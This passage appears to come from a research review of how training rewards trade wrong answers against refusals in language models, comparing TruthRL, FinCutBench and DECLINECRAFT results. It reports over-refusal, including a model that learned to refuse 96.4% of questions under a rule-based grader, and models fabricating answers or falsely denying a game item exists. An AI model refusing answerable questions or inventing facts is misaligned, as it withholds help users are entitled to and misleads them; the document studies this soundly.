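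The grader can matter much more during training. When *TruthRL* replaced the language-model grader with a rule-based one, the trained model refused 96.4% of the questions and got the other 3.6% wrong. Rule-based grading often marks correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so answering earns less reward than it should. This probably explains why the model learned to refuse almost every question.

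The largest discrepancies appear when one team reruns another's method. Both teams below tested the same models on Natural Questions without giving them documents. Each cell gives correct, wrong and refused rates in percent.

| Model and method | In *TruthRL* | In Gao and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 43.9 / 49.2 / 6.9 | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 25.9 / 42.5 / 31.6 | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 |
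| Llama-3.1-8B, RLKF | 33.2 / 37.9 / 28.9 | 28.7 / 40.6 / 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, flat reward | 43.8 / 30.9 / 25.3 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flat reward | 23.5 / 25.0 / 51.5 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |

Compared with Gao and colleagues' own flat-reward run, KARL gave Qwen 1.3 additional wrong answers for each recovered one. But compared with the figures in *TruthRL*, the same KARL model gives 2.8 points more correct answers and 0.8 points fewer wrong ones.

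Neither baseline is the right one, since the two teams trained on different questions and only the *TruthRL* models reasoned before answering. The comparison shows that the number of wrong answers per recovered answer depends heavily on choices unrelated to the method.

### Do larger and newer models face the same trade?

*TruthRL* applied its three-way reward to models of several sizes. The table compares each trained model with its untrained version on CRAG.

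| Model | Wrong before training | Change in correct | Change in wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.1% | +1.9 | −23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.4% | −7.0 | −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | +1.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | +7.8 | −24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.1% | +2.0 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.4% | −0.6 | −9.1 |

Training removed about a third of the wrong answers from the two largest models and more than half from the others. The two largest still gave about as many correct answers as before. That is a good result, but without reported scores for a version of either model that always answers, we can't tell how many questions the trained versions refused when they could have answered.

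*TruthRL* also tests GPT-5 on its four question sets. On average, GPT-5 got 65.1% right and 28.3% wrong and refused 6.6%. The trained Llama-3.3-70B got 50.9% right and 21.0% wrong and refused 28.1%. GPT-5 is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more harm than about 1.9 correct answers do good. Most of the *TruthRL* researchers work at Meta, so the paper is a developer's account of a refusal reward, but its experiments use open models and it doesn't describe how any commercial product was trained.

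Newer models are also difficult to test because the tester has to know which questions a model could have answered. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to find when a model's knowledge ends by looking for the month in which its accuracy settles at a lower level. They wrote 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and assigned each question to the month when the fact became public.

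For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, that month was June 2026, although OpenAI gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April. Astra's standard test period runs from September 2025 to September 2026. Nine of its 13 months, or about 69% of the questions, come before the measured boundary, so the dates alone would not justify a high refusal rate over this period.

But the model may not know facts from before its boundary either. On questions about facts from January 2025, the month before its boundary, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 37.0% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. If the model either knows a fact or guesses at random, it knew only about 16% of the answers. Refusing most of those questions would have been reasonable.

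*FinCutBench* forces the model to pick an option for its main results and allows "I don't know" in a supplementary test. Comparing the two can mislead unless the tester corrects for guessing. For example, a model might get 55% right when forced to choose, but decline 90% of the questions when free to refuse and get 95% of the rest right. Its correct rate falls from 55% to 9.5%, which looks like 45.5 points of wrongful refusals. On the same assumption about guessing, the model could answer 40% of the questions without guessing, so about 30 points of the drop are wrongful refusals and the other 15 are lost lucky guesses.

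Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, avoid lucky guesses by using open-ended questions about the video game Minecraft. They gave 27 models a tool for searching the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of their 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in that version, and 300 are about features added to the wiki later. They also asked the 300 questions without the search tool, to check whether a model had learned about these features in training.

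One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older wiki mentions only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said the item didn't exist and so provided 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without the wiki, made up the number 8. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as a correct refusal, since Qwen had no grounds for denying that the item exists.

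Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted that it lacked the answer. Letting models reason before replying, without the search tool, made correct refusals significantly rarer in 8 of 13 models and more common in none. Many of the lost refusals became denials like Qwen's. Counting denials as refusals changes the findings about both reasoning and release date.

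The results for search hold under both definitions. Searching the wiki once made correct refusals more common in 38 of 40 configurations, where a configuration is one model with reasoning on or off. Allowing up to two more searches then made them less common in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

A rise of 0.8 points means about six more correct answers among the 700 answerable questions. If a fabricated answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a drop of about two points in correct refusals on the other 300 questions would cancel the gain. If only 5% of questions lacked an answer, the drop would have to be about 15 points.
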